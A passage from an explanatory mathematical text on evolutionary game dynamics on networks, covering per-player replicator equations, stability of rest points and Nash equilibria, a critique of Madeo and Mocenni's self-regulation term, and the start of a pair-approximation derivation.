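- x_4' = x_4(1 − x_4)[(σ_C + σ_D)x_1 − σ_D]

Suppose they play the rowing game with σ_C = 3.5 and σ_D = 1.5, so that rowing gives the higher payoff if more than 30% of a player's partners row. Player 1 starts at 0.2 and the others at 0.5. Player 1's neighbours average 0.5, so x_1 rises at a rate of 0.48. Player 4's only neighbour is player 1, who starts at 0.2, so x_4 falls at a rate of 0.125. The average over all four players is 0.425, and a mixed population with that share of rowers would move towards everyone rowing.

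### Following the slope of one's own payoff

The equation has a second reading that does not need the internal population. Player v's summed payoff is Π_v = x_v f_vC + (1 − x_v)f_vD. Neither f_vC nor f_vD depends on x_v, so the payoff is a straight line in x_v, and its slope is f_vC − f_vD. Hence

**x_v' = x_v(1 − x_v) ∂Π_v/∂x_v.**

The symbol ∂Π_v/∂x_v is the rate at which Π_v changes with x_v while the neighbours' levels stay fixed. Madeo and Mocenni use this form in their 2018 paper on self-regulation. A player's level of cooperation rises if more cooperation would increase its own payoff, and falls if more cooperation would reduce that payoff.

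The factor x_v(1 − x_v) determines how strongly the player responds to the slope. It is 0.25 when x_v is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when x_v is 0.99 or 0.01. Selection has little effect when nearly all members of the internal population have the same strategy, because there is little variation to select from. When all of them have the same strategy, the player never changes, however steep the slope.

The slope leaves out the effect of the player's choice on others. In the donation game it is −c k_v, whatever the benefit b. If the centre of the path raises its level of cooperation by 0.1, it loses 0.2 and each end gains 0.5, but only the loss enters the centre's equation.

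If payoffs are averages instead of sums, Π_v, f_vC and f_vD all shrink by a factor of k_v. The slope does too, and the equation becomes

x_v' = x_v(1 − x_v)[(σ_C + σ_D)m_v − σ_D].

Degree no longer multiplies the rate of change, but it still affects how many players contribute to m_v, and so how much each neighbour influences it.

### When the classical equation returns

Suppose payoffs are averages, all players have the same payoff table and all start from the same mix. Try a solution in which everybody always has the same level of cooperation, x. The average of any number of neighbours at x is x, so m_v = x for every player on every network. Each player's equation then becomes

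x' = x(1 − x)[(σ_C + σ_D)x − σ_D],

which is the equation for a mixed population. Since a given starting point allows only one solution, this is the one the players follow. Mocenni states the result as a theorem for any adjacency matrix whose rows each add up to 1, and dividing each row by the player's degree produces such a matrix. The one requirement on the network is that everyone has at least one neighbour.

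With summed payoffs, the factor k_v remains. Players who start with the same mix but have different degrees change at different speeds, so their mixes soon differ unless they start at a rest point. On a regular network, every factor equals k, so the players keep the same mix and follow the classical equation k times as fast.

Identical starts are essential, as Mocenni's simulations of six players in a coordination game show. The game pays 1 if two players match and 0 if they don't, so a mixed population goes to whichever strategy has more than half at the outset. Mocenni varied the starting levels of the first strategy:

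| Starting levels | Average at the start | Levels at t = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | All at 1 |
| One peripheral player at 0.01, the rest at 0.99 | 0.83 | All at 1 |
| The central player at 0.01, the rest at 0.99 | 0.83 | All at 0.5 |
| The central player and one other at 0.01, the rest at 0.99 | 0.66 | All at 0 |

In a mixed population, all four averages would lead to 1. On the network, the result depends on both the number of dissenters and their positions.

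Some players can also share an equation even when the whole network does not. In *Lumping evolutionary game dynamics on networks*, Iacobelli, Madeo and Mocenni (2016) identify groups of players who behave identically if their payoffs and starting levels are equivalent, and merge each group into a single node. In the four-player network, players 2 and 3 have interchangeable positions, so three equations are enough if both players start at the same level. A star with 1,000 identical leaves needs only two equations, one for the hub and one for the leaves.

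### The donation game on a three-player path

In the donation game σ_C + σ_D is zero, so the neighbours' average drops out. With summed payoffs,

**x_v' = −c k_v x_v(1 − x_v).**

Each player's equation can therefore be solved on its own. The odds of cooperation, x_v/(1 − x_v), shrink exponentially at rate c k_v:

x_v(t)/(1 − x_v(t)) = [x_v(0)/(1 − x_v(0))] e^(−c k_v t).

On the path, a starting level of 0.9 gives odds of 9. With c = 1, the centre's odds at t = 2 are 9e^(−4) = 0.165, so its level of cooperation is 0.165/1.165, or about 0.14. Each end has odds of 9e^(−2) = 1.218, so its level is about 0.55.

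| Time | Centre (degree 2) | Each end (degree 1) | Centre's payoff | Each end's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 7.20 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 6.58 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 5.21 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 1.41 | −0.13 |

The ends pass through the same levels as the centre, but take twice as long. The centre profits from this delay. At t = 2 it has almost stopped donating and still earns 5.21, while each end earns almost nothing. By t = 4 the ends earn less than the 0 that mutual defection would give them. All three payoffs then approach 0.

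If payoffs were averaged instead of summed, every player would be at 0.55 at t = 2, so the difference between the centre and the ends comes entirely from summing.

How fast players adjust can change where they end up in games where the best choice depends on the neighbours, but not in the donation game. One example is the coordination game from Mocenni's simulations, played on a star with five leaves, with the hub starting at 0.01 and the leaves at 0.99. Under averaged payoffs, the hub rises as fast as the leaves fall, and they meet at 0.5. Under summed payoffs, the hub adjusts five times as strongly, so it reaches 0.5 while the leaves are still at about 0.98. The leaves then start rising again, and everyone ends up at 1.

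### Every strict prisoner's dilemma ends in defection

The neighbours' levels cancel in the donation game but not in other prisoner's dilemmas. In those games, a sufficiently cooperative neighbourhood might keep a player cooperating unless the dilemma is strict, meaning that σ_C is negative and σ_D is positive.

Rewrite the square bracket as σ_C m_v − σ_D(1 − m_v). This is a weighted average of σ_C and −σ_D, and both of these are negative. Let s be the smaller of their sizes, |σ_C| and σ_D. Whatever the neighbours do, the bracket is then at most −s. Dividing the per-player equation by x_v(1 − x_v) shows that the logarithm of the odds changes at a rate of k_v times the bracket, so

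**x_v(t)/(1 − x_v(t)) ≤ [x_v(0)/(1 − x_v(0))] e^(−k_v s t).**

The right-hand side goes to zero for any player who has a neighbour and starts below 1. A player who starts at exactly 1 stays there, but its neighbours still end up defecting, because the bracket equals σ_C, which is negative, even when all of a player's neighbours cooperate fully.

Neighbours can affect how quickly a player's level of cooperation falls. In a game with σ_C = −2 and σ_D = 1, the incentive to defect is twice as strong against cooperators as against defectors. A player with three neighbours who starts at 0.9 takes between 1.1 and 2.3 units of time to fall to 0.01, depending on what the neighbours do.

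Madeo and Mocenni (2018) argue from the sign alone that cooperation declines towards full defection, because x_v' is never positive. But that sign also allows cooperation to level off above zero. The bound with s rules this out and shows that the conclusion depends on s being greater than zero.

The players don't have to share a payoff table. *A Note on the Pure Nash Equilibria for Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Moraes, 2021) gives each player its own σ_C and σ_D, and Madeo and colleagues allow a different table for each opponent and a different weight for each link. If all these games are strict prisoner's dilemmas, each neighbour adds a negative term to the player's payoff difference, so the same proof applies.

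Cooperation can therefore survive only if something changes the difference between the payoffs of cooperating and defecting. One option is the self-regulation term in *Self-regulation versus social influence for promoting cooperation on networks*, which depends on the player's own level of cooperation. Another is an outside incentive. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) adds an adjustable term u to the payoff difference, starting with the mixed population. If every donation game on a network included this incentive, the per-player equation would become x_v' = k_v(u − c)x_v(1 − x_v). Cooperation would then grow for every player once u exceeded c, and fastest for those with the most neighbours.

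### Why some cooperation survived in the 2013 simulations

Madeo and Mocenni's 2013 paper nevertheless reports simulations of a prisoner's dilemma in which some cooperation survived without any such addition. The payoffs were R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = P = 0, which give σ_C = −0.5 and σ_D = 0. Because σ_D is zero, the dilemma is not strict and s is zero. Mocenni's 2014 presentation describes the result as the resilience of cooperation in a "non strict" prisoner's dilemma.

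For games with R = 1 and P = 0, Madeo and Mocenni (2021), in *Consensus towards Partially Cooperative Strategies in Self-Regulated Evolutionary Games on Networks*, write the slope of a player's payoff as k_v[(1 − T − S)m_v + S]. With T = 1.5 and S = 0, this leaves −0.5k_v m_v, and the equation is

x_v' = −0.5 k_v m_v x_v(1 − x_v).

A player gains by defecting only against neighbours who cooperate. Against defectors, its payoff is 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Once all its neighbours defect, it therefore has no incentive to change and keeps its remaining level of cooperation.

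Two linked players are enough to see this. Player 1 starts at 0.99 and player 2 at 0.01. Their equations are

x_1' = −0.5 x_1 x_2(1 − x_1) and x_2' = −0.5 x_1 x_2(1 − x_2).

The levels of defection, 1 − x_1 and 1 − x_2, both grow at the same relative rate, 0.5x_1x_2, so their ratio stays at its initial value of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. Player 2 ends in full defection, with 1 − x_2 = 1, so player 1 ends with 1 − x_1 = 1/99. Player 1's level of cooperation falls from 0.99 to 0.9899.

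Less cooperation survives when the players start closer together. If they start at 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.1/0.2, and the more cooperative player ends at 0.5. If both start at 0.9, the ratio is 1 and both end at 0. This last case is the classical equation again. Cooperation then declines very slowly, taking about 211 units of time to fall from 0.9 to 0.01, so it could easily appear to survive in a short simulation.

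Unequal degrees can have the same effect as unequal starting levels. If the three players on the path all start at 0.9 again, but with these payoffs summed over neighbours, the centre changes faster because it has two cooperating neighbours to exploit. It reaches full defection while the ends are still partly cooperative, and the ends stay at 0.68 permanently. With averaged payoffs, all three would go to 0 together.

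Each player's level of cooperation falls or stays constant, so it must settle at some value. A player who started below 1 can settle above zero only if all its neighbours have gone to zero, so no two of these surviving cooperators can be neighbours. On the path, each end earns 0, and the centre earns 1.5 × 0.68 from each end, or 2.05 in total. Mutual cooperation has disappeared. The remaining cooperation is one-sided, and the cooperators would earn the same by defecting. Mocenni and colleagues show that continua of rest points arise more generally when the players with mixed strategies have no links to each other.

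A small cost of cooperating with a defector removes the effect. Change S from 0 to −0.1, so that σ_D = 0.1, and let the two linked players start at 0.99 and 0.01 again. Player 1's equation becomes

x_1' = −x_1(1 − x_1)(0.4x_2 + 0.1).

After player 2 has stopped cooperating, the term 0.1 keeps pushing player 1 towards defection. Player 1's cooperation falls to 0.5 at about t = 46 and to 0.01 at about t = 92. A simulation stopped at t = 30 would miss most of this decline, because player 1 would still be at 0.83. The time needed is inversely proportional to P − S, so with S = −0.01 player 1 would take about 460 units of time to reach 0.5.

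## Finding where the per-player equations settle

Simulating the per-player equations shows where one set of starting levels leads, and only for as long as the simulation runs. A direct calculation can instead find every state in which all players stop changing, and then test whether they return to it after a small disturbance. It takes three steps:

1. List the rest points, where every player's rate of change is zero.
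2. Find out which rest points are Nash equilibria, where no player could earn more by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.
3. Compute the Jacobian, a matrix showing how sensitive each player's rate of change is to every player's level of cooperation.

The Jacobian helps show whether a rest point is asymptotically stable, meaning that players who start close enough to it stay close and eventually converge to it.

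### Rest points and Nash equilibria

Let g_v be player v's incentive to cooperate, which is its summed payoff from cooperating minus its summed payoff from defecting. The per-player equation is then

x_v' = x_v(1 − x_v)g_v, with g_v = k_v[(σ_C + σ_D)m_v − σ_D].

The right-hand side is zero if the player fully defects (x_v = 0), fully cooperates (x_v = 1) or is indifferent (g_v = 0). A state is a rest point if every player meets one of these conditions. All 2^N pure states, in which nobody mixes, are therefore rest points. If σ_C and σ_D have the same sign, the state in which everyone cooperates at level x* = σ_D/(σ_C + σ_D) is also a rest point on any network.

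A Nash equilibrium must meet stricter conditions than a rest point. A defector must have g_v ≤ 0, a cooperator must have g_v ≥ 0, and a player who mixes must have g_v = 0, since otherwise the player would gain by changing strategy. Any player who meets the relevant condition has a rate of change of zero, so every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.

A rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a player with a pure strategy keeps it whatever its incentive. On the four-player network from earlier, all 16 pure states are rest points of the donation game. Full cooperation is one of them, although each player would gain c k_v by defecting. Only full defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is strict, meaning that every player would lose by changing its strategy.

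The entries of the Jacobian are

**J_vv = (1 − 2x_v)g_v and J_vw = x_v(1 − x_v)(σ_C + σ_D)a_vw for v ≠ w.**

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a rest point give the growth rates of small deviations from that point. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, every small deviation dies out and the rest point is asymptotically stable. If at least one has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the test is inconclusive.

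At a pure state, x_v(1 − x_v) is zero for every player, so the Jacobian is diagonal and each eigenvalue belongs to one player. The eigenvalue is g_v for a defector and −g_v for a cooperator. All the eigenvalues are negative exactly when the state is a strict Nash equilibrium. For the donation game with c = 1 on the four-player network, they are −3, −2, −2 and −1 at full defection, and 3, 2, 2 and 1 at full cooperation. The game determines their signs, and their sizes here equal the players' degrees, so players with more neighbors leave cooperation faster.

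### Finding pure equilibria by counting neighbours

Checking every pure state soon becomes impractical, because 18 players already have 262,144 of them. Moraes reduces the work by counting neighbours. If N_C of a player's neighbours cooperate and N_D defect, its incentive is

g_v = σ_C N_C − σ_D N_D.

In a coordination game, a player with only one neighbour must match that neighbour in any pure equilibrium. On a star, this leaves only full cooperation and full defection. Moraes also analyses a network of 18 players, in which ten players are each linked only to one player in a chain formed by the other eight. Similar reasoning sorts the players into four groups whose members must all choose the same strategy, which leaves 2^4 = 16 candidates, eight of which are strict Nash equilibria.

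In some games, such as the snowdrift game, a player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other player does. *Pure Nash equilibriums and independent dominating sets in evolutionary games on networks* (Mocenni and Moraes, 2024) connects the equilibria of these games to independent dominating sets, a standard object in graph theory. A set of players is independent if no two of them are linked, and dominating if every player outside the set has a neighbour in it.

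The snowdrift game with b = 5 and c = 1 shows why such sets matter. Its incentive is g_v = 4N_D − 0.5N_C, so one defecting neighbour outweighs up to seven cooperating ones. If nobody has more than eight neighbours, a player does better to cooperate when at least one neighbour defects, and to defect when none does. In equilibrium, no two defectors are neighbours and every cooperator has a defecting neighbour, so the defectors form an independent dominating set.

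The four-player network has three such sets: player 1 alone, players 2 and 4, and players 3 and 4. So only three of the 16 pure states are strict Nash equilibria. Three quarters of the players shovel in the first equilibrium and half in the other two, compared with 89% in a mixed population.

For the defectors to form an independent dominating set, it is enough that σ_D/σ_C is greater than k_v − 1 for every player, and the cooperators form one if σ_C/σ_D is greater than k_v − 1 for every player. High degrees make both conditions harder to meet, and when neither holds, one has to go back to counting. In Moraes's example of eight players with at most five neighbours each, there are nine strict equilibria when σ_C/σ_D is above 4 and two when it equals 2.

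We can easily build one independent dominating set by picking any player, crossing out its neighbours, and repeating with the players who are left until nobody remains. Finding all such sets can take much longer, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### States with mixing players are never asymptotically stable

In June 2026, Mocenni and colleagues analysed rest points at which some players are pure and others mix. Their argument also works if everyone mixes:

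1. A mixing player at a rest point is indifferent, so g_v = 0.
2. Its incentive depends on its neighbours' levels and not on its own. If it changes its own level slightly, it remains indifferent, so its diagonal entry in the Jacobian is zero.
3. In a pure player's row, every entry off the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are therefore the pure players' diagonal entries together with the eigenvalues of the block that contains only the mixing players.
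4. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. For the mixing players' block, this sum is zero.
5. If all the eigenvalues of this block had negative real parts, their sum would be negative. At least one must therefore have a real part of zero or more.

If at least two mixing players are neighbours, and σ_C + σ_D has the same sign for all the mixing players, the block has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue. The rest point is then unstable, because players move towards it along some directions and away from it along others.

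These steps do not settle the case where all the real parts in the block are zero. Suppose two players are linked, and one gains by matching the other, while the other gains by not matching. The eigenvalues at one half are then ±i/2, and the Jacobian alone cannot rule out a slow inward spiral.

A change of variable closes the gap. Let y_v be the logarithm of player v's odds of cooperation, ln[x_v/(1 − x_v)]. For a mixing player, the per-player equation becomes

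**y_v' = g_v.**

No mixing player's rate of change depends on its own y_v. So if a cloud of starting points moves under these equations, with the pure players fixed, the cloud can change shape but its volume stays the same. Near an asymptotically stable state, the cloud would have to shrink towards a single point, which is impossible.

This volume argument is much older than the 2026 paper. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) credits Akin with discovering it for the replicator equation and extends it to a broad family of learning rules. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) credits a 1995 proof by Ritzberger and Weibull. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) treats it as well known that if members of each population play only against other populations, the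 asymptotically stable states are exactly the strict Nash equilibria. For networks, *Graphical Nash Equilibria and Replicator Dynamics on Complex Networks* had already shown that every asymptotically stable state is a strict pure equilibrium.

Mocenni and colleagues describe the states that fail the test in more detail. They call the instability "specific to networked replicator dynamics", but the argument depends only on the assumption that members of the same node never play each other, not on the shape of the network. It therefore applies to the complete graph and to a single pair of players.

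### Two linked players

Take a game with R = P = 0 and S = T = 1, in which two players each earn 1 if they choose different strategies and 0 if they choose the same one. Both σ_C and σ_D are −1, so the equations for two linked players are

x_1' = x_1(1 − x_1)(1 − 2x_2) and x_2' = x_2(1 − x_2)(1 − 2x_1).

When both players are at one half, neither can gain by changing. This is a Nash equilibrium, and its Jacobian is

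| | Player 1's level | Player 2's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1's rate of change** | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Player 2's rate of change** | −1/2 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are −1/2 and +1/2. The negative eigenvalue applies when both players deviate by the same amount in the same direction. If both start at 0.6, each has a reason to cooperate less, and they return to one half together. The positive eigenvalue applies when the players deviate in opposite directions. If player 1 is slightly above one half and player 2 slightly below, player 1 gains by cooperating more and player 2 by cooperating less.

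Two players who start with the same mixed strategy therefore both settle at one half, while any difference between their starting strategies leads to one full cooperator and one full defector. The difference between their log-odds, y_1 − y_2, changes at a rate of 2(x_1 − x_2), so the player who starts higher keeps moving further ahead. If the players start at 0.51 and 0.49, they take about 11 units of time to reach 0.99 and 0.01.

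In a mixed population, the same game gives x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), and x = 1/2 is stable, as x* is in the snowdrift game. The population can deviate only through a change in the overall share, which corresponds to the two linked players moving together. Nothing in it corresponds to one player going up while the other goes down.

The same reasoning explains a result from Mocenni's simulations of a coordination game, in which a hub starting at 0.01 and leaves starting at 0.99 all ended at one half. In a coordination game the signs are reversed, so opposite deviations shrink and equal ones grow. The hub and the leaves started equally far from one half, on opposite sides, which put them on the only kind of path that leads to that value. If the hub had started at 0.02, everyone would have ended at 1. Madeo and Mocenni found a similar sensitivity in 2013. When they raised the payoff for matching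 on the second strategy from 1 to 1.1, all the players ended up using that strategy.

### Three players in a row

Mocenni and colleagues illustrate the possible types of rest point with three players in a row. In the basic game, each player earns 1 for matching a neighbour and 0 otherwise. In two of the examples, some players earn 3 instead of 1 when they and a neighbour both cooperate.

| Who earns 3 for mutual cooperation | Rest point (centre, first end, second end) | Eigenvalues | Nash equilibrium? |
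| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | (m, 1, 0), for any m | 0, 1 − 2m, 2m − 1 | Only if m = 1/2 |
| The centre | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | Yes |
| The centre and the second end | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −0.71, 0.71, 1 | No |

In the first example, the centre has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so it is indifferent at every level, which creates a continuum of rest points. Unless m is one half, one of the end players would gain by switching, and the corresponding eigenvalue is positive.

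At m = 1/2 all three eigenvalues are zero, so the Jacobian doesn't determine stability, but the equations show that the state is unstable. If the centre moves to 0.51 and the second end to 0.001, the second end gains by cooperating more, because the centre cooperates more than half of the time. The centre also gains by cooperating more, because its neighbours' average is now above one half. All three players end up cooperating.

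In the second and third examples, the centre and the first end are linked and both play mixed strategies, which produces the eigenvalues of ±0.71. The third eigenvalue belongs to the second end, which defects. In the second example, this player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the third, it would earn more by cooperating, so the state is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium.

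### Adding self-regulation

Under the original per-player equation, every strict prisoner's dilemma ends in defection. Madeo and Mocenni's self-regulation term can change this. Let

h(y) = (σ_C + σ_D)y − σ_D

be the incentive to cooperate with one opponent whose level of cooperation is y. The equation in *Self-regulation versus social influence for promoting cooperation on networks* is

**x_v' = x_v(1 − x_v)[k_v h(m_v) − β_v h(x_v)].**

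The first term in the bracket is the incentive from the original equation. The second is the self-regulation term, with strength β_v. In a prisoner's dilemma, h is negative, so subtracting it pushes the player towards cooperation.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma use a number ρ, which is the larger of |σ_C| and σ_D divided by the smaller:

- If β_v > k_v for every player, full cooperation is asymptotically stable and full defection is unstable.
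- If β_v > ρk_v for every player, full cooperation follows from any start at which everyone cooperates at least a little.
- If β_v < k_v/ρ for every player, full defection follows from any start at which nobody cooperates fully.

The first result comes from the Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are |σ_C|(k_v − β_v) at full cooperation and −σ_D(k_v − β_v) at full defection. Both change sign at β_v = k_v. Madeo and Mocenni prove the second result with a function that keeps falling until everyone cooperates. A shorter proof relies on h always lying between σ_C and −σ_D. If β_v > ρk_v, even the weakest self-regulation term is larger than the strongest temptation, so the bracket is positive whatever the other players do. If β_v < k_v/ρ, the bracket is always negative. The last two conditions can therefore also be applied to one player at a time.

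For a player with k = 10 in the game with R = 1, T = 3, S = −1 and P = 0, σ_C = −2 and σ_D = 1, so ρ = 2. The player certainly cooperates if β is above 20 and certainly defects if β is below 5. If β is between 5 and 20, the outcome can depend on the player's neighbours and on where it starts. The bracket is β(1 + x_v) − 10(1 + m_v), so the player's cooperation level x_v rises whenever it is above 10(1 + m_v)/β − 1.

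With T = 2 and S = −2, ρ is again 2, but a player now gains more by defecting against defectors than against cooperators. The table gives the outcome in each game for a player with ten neighbours, if the player starts strictly between 0 and 1 and its neighbours never change.

| β | T = 3, S = −1, neighbours defect | T = 3, S = −1, neighbours cooperate | T = 2, S = −2, neighbours defect | T = 2, S = −2, neighbours cooperate |
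| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| 8 | Cooperates if it starts above 0.25 | Defects | Defects | Settles at 0.75 |
| 12 | Cooperates | Cooperates if it starts above 0.67 | Settles at 0.33 | Cooperates |
| 25 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the first game, cooperating neighbours make a player less likely to cooperate, because they are more tempting to exploit. In the second game, they make cooperation easier, so a few cooperators can lead their neighbours to cooperate too.

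The borderline case β_v = k_v shows this difference most clearly. The bracket then reduces to k_v(σ_C + σ_D)(m_v − x_v), so each player moves towards its neighbours' average if σ_C + σ_D is positive, as in the second game, and away from it if the sum is negative. Madeo and Mocenni's simulations with 100 players fit this analysis. Players in the second game settled on a shared partial level of cooperation, while those in the first split into full cooperators and full defectors.

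### Self-regulation and mixed states

The added term depends on x_v, so it also changes the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, which were zero and made mixed states unstable. In a 2021 paper, Madeo and Mocenni show that the state in which everyone mixes at x* becomes stable in a coordination game if β_v > k_v for every player. In a snowdrift game, the condition β_v < −k_v guarantees stability.

In the internal-population model, a negative β_v means that members of the same node also play each other. In the example of two linked players, β = −1 means that members meet others from their own node as often as members of the other node. The eigenvalues become −1 and 0, so the average returns to one half but differences between the nodes remain. With β = −2, the eigenvalues are −1/2 and −3/2, and both nodes return to one half. The mixed population is likewise stable because its members can meet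 others from the group whose share is changing.

Random switching between strategies can also stabilise mixed states. Bauer and colleagues add a term M(c − x), which pulls each strategy's share x towards a fixed value c at rate M. With c = 1/2, it lowers both eigenvalues of the two-player example by M, so the mixed state becomes stable only if M exceeds 1/2. Even rare switching can be enough in games where the players would otherwise cycle.

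### Which degrees cooperate in simulations

*Self-regulation versus social influence for promoting cooperation on networks* reports simulations of the two prisoner's dilemmas above on 500 networks of 1,000 players for each network type. All players had the same β and started at random levels. The paper mainly compares random networks, where every pair of players is equally likely to be linked, with scale-free networks, where many players have few links and a few hubs have very many.

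On networks with an average degree of 10, the number of cooperators grew as β increased from 0 to 20. At the lower values of β, cooperation was more common on scale-free networks than on random ones.

The proven thresholds explain only part of this. On a random network with an average degree of 10, they determine the outcomes for the following expected shares of players.

| β | Certain to cooperate | Certain to defect | Not settled by the thresholds |
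| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.3% (degree 2 or less) | 42% (degree 11 or more) | 58% |
| 10 | 3% (degree 4 or less) | 0.2% (degree 21 or more) | 97% |
| 20 | 46% (degree 9 or less) | Almost none (degree 41 or more) | 54% |

The simulations are therefore the main evidence for intermediate values of β. In one set with β = 10, the players who cooperated more than their neighbours had low or intermediate degrees, and those who cooperated less had high degrees. Madeo and Mocenni's 2018 simulations on scale-free networks of 100 players, with β = 15, showed a similar pattern. Players with few neighbours cooperated and hubs defected. Those in between either cooperated fully or defected fully when T = 3, and cooperated partially when T = 2.

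A third set of simulations fixed β at 5 and varied the average degree from 2 to 12. Except at very low average degrees, regular networks had the least cooperation and scale-free networks the most. The thresholds may explain this pattern. If everyone has 12 neighbours, β is below 12/2 = 6 and everyone defects. An irregular network with the same average has some players with fewer than 10 neighbours, who may still cooperate. If everyone has two neighbours, β is above 2 × 2 = 4 and everyone cooperates, but an irregular network with this average has some better-connected players who may defect.

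This advantage for players with few neighbours depends on summing payoffs. Each player's equation balances the total payoff from k_v games with neighbours against a self-regulation term whose strength does not grow with k_v. If the payoffs were averaged instead and the self-regulation term stayed the same, the thresholds would be 1/ρ, 1 and ρ for players of every degree.

### Does self-regulation explain cooperation?

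Suppose that all players currently cooperate at the same level x. The bracket in the self-regulated equation then becomes

(k_v − β_v)h(x).

This is the game's own incentive multiplied by k_v − β_v. If β_v is greater than k_v, the multiplier is negative and every incentive to defect becomes an incentive to cooperate. Cooperation is therefore stable exactly when the added term reverses the dilemma. The theorems are correct about what follows from such a term, but they do not explain why people would have it.

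For the donation game the reversal does not even require equal levels. Since h is always −c and ρ = 1, the equation is

**x_v' = c(β_v − k_v)x_v(1 − x_v).**

On the three-player path with β = 1.5, the end players, who have one neighbour each, go to full cooperation, while the centre player, who has two, goes to full defection. With b = 5 and c = 1, the centre player's final payoff is 10 and each end player's is −1.

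The benefit b is again missing from the equation. If b were 0.5, two cooperators would earn −0.5 each, less than the 0 they would earn by both defecting. Even then, players with β_v > k_v would all end up cooperating.

Madeo and Mocenni justify the self-regulation term psychologically, citing the view that humans have an innate tendency to cooperate even against their self-interest, and research on conflict between intuition and deliberation. They describe self-regulation as an imagined game against oneself, in which a player asks what it would earn if its opponent behaved as it does. Their 2021 paper also describes it as seeing the interaction from the other person's point of view.

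However, the formula does not match this description. In the donation game, a player who meets a copy of itself earns (b − c)x, so its payoff rises with cooperation at a rate of b − c. This would add β_v(b − c) to the bracket. Cooperation would then grow if β_v exceeded k_v c/(b − c), which is k_v/4 in the running example, and would never grow if b were below c. In Madeo and Mocenni's formula, the imagined opponent's level instead stays fixed while the player changes its own. This gives −c, the ordinary incentive to defect. They then subtract this term to represent resistance to temptation, a step that does not follow from imagining a game against oneself.

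To test the explanation, one would have to measure β_v separately from the cooperation it is meant to explain. One could estimate it from a person's choices with a few partners, then predict that person's choices with more partners or different payoffs. *Modeling pluralism and self-regulation explains the emergence of cooperation in networked societies* (Madeo, Salvatore and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that everyone shares the same socio-cultural parameters. Separate measurement matters even more if people differ, because a modeller who can choose each person's β_v afterwards can fit the equation to almost any pattern of cooperators and defectors.

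The equation predicts that, in a donation game, a person who cooperates with few partners will move towards defection once the number of partners exceeds β_v, and that raising b while c stays the same will make no difference. If people instead cooperated more as b rose, that would count against this form of self-regulation and fit the version based on b − c better.

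## Deriving one equation for the whole network when players copy neighbours

The population equation tracks the share x of cooperators on a large regular network. Each player has a pure strategy, either cooperate or defect, and changes it by copying a neighbour. The donation game can end in full cooperation under this equation, whereas under the per-player equations it ends in defection on every network. Cooperation can spread because copying makes neighbours resemble each other, so cooperators receive more donations than defectors do.

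Ohtsuki and Nowak derived the equation for networks where every player has the same degree k > 2. The derivation below uses death-birth updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. A player's payoff Π is the sum of its payoffs from playing each neighbour, its fitness is 1 + δΠ, and selection is weak, meaning δ is small.

### Tracking pairs of neighbours

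A player's payoff depends on its neighbours' strategies, so x alone does not determine who wins an empty place. Knowing the chance that two neighbours both cooperate would help, but how this chance changes depends on the strategies in groups of three players, how those change depends on groups of four, and so on.

Pair approximation stops this chain at pairs. It tracks the strategies of linked players and assumes that the strategies of players further away add no information. For example, when a player dies and one of its neighbours is a cooperator, the approximation gives that cooperator's other neighbours the same chance of cooperating as the neighbours of any cooperator, whatever the dead player's strategy was.

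Wang and colleagues list three conditions for this: an infinite population, equal degrees and no triangles. Strictly, the method applies only to an infinite tree in which every player has k neighbours. Large random regular networks approximate such a tree because short loops become rare as the network grows.

Let q be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_D the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. Every link between a cooperator and a defector has two ends, and counting from either end must give the same number:

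x(1 − q) = (1 − x)q_D.

So x and q together determine q_D, and the whole state of the network reduces to two numbers.

### Why q settles before x moves

When δ = 0, a random neighbour's strategy fills the empty place. Cooperators gain a player when a defector dies and a cooperator replaces it, which has probability (1 − x)q_D. They lose one with probability x(1 − q). These probabilities are equal, so x does not change on average.

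The number of cooperating pairs can still change. When a cooperator replaces a defector, the newcomer is linked to the neighbour it came from, which cooperates, and to k − 1 others, each of which cooperates with probability q_D. The replacement therefore creates 1 + (k − 1)q_D cooperating pairs on average. When a defector replaces a cooperator, one neighbour certainly defects, and the replacement breaks (k − 1)q pairs. Both events are equally common, so the number of pairs stops changing when

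1 + (k − 1)q_D = (k − 1)q.

Together with the link count, this gives

**q = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) and q_D = x − x/(k − 1).**

With k = 4 and half the players cooperating, q is 2/3 and q_D is 1/3. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, explain the formula by ancestry. With probability 1/(k − 1), two neighbours inherited their strategy from a common ancestor, so they play the same one. Otherwise, the neighbour is effectively a random member of the population.

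If one unit of time is long enough for each player to die once on average, a small deviation of q from the formula shrinks at rate 2(k − 2)/k. This rate is 1 for k = 4, so q settles within a few units. The share x changes only because payoffs differ, at a speed proportional to δ. In the running example with k = 4 and δ = 0.01, cooperators need about 1,380 units to grow from 1% to 99%. We can therefore treat q as always having the value the formula gives for the current x, which leaves one equation.

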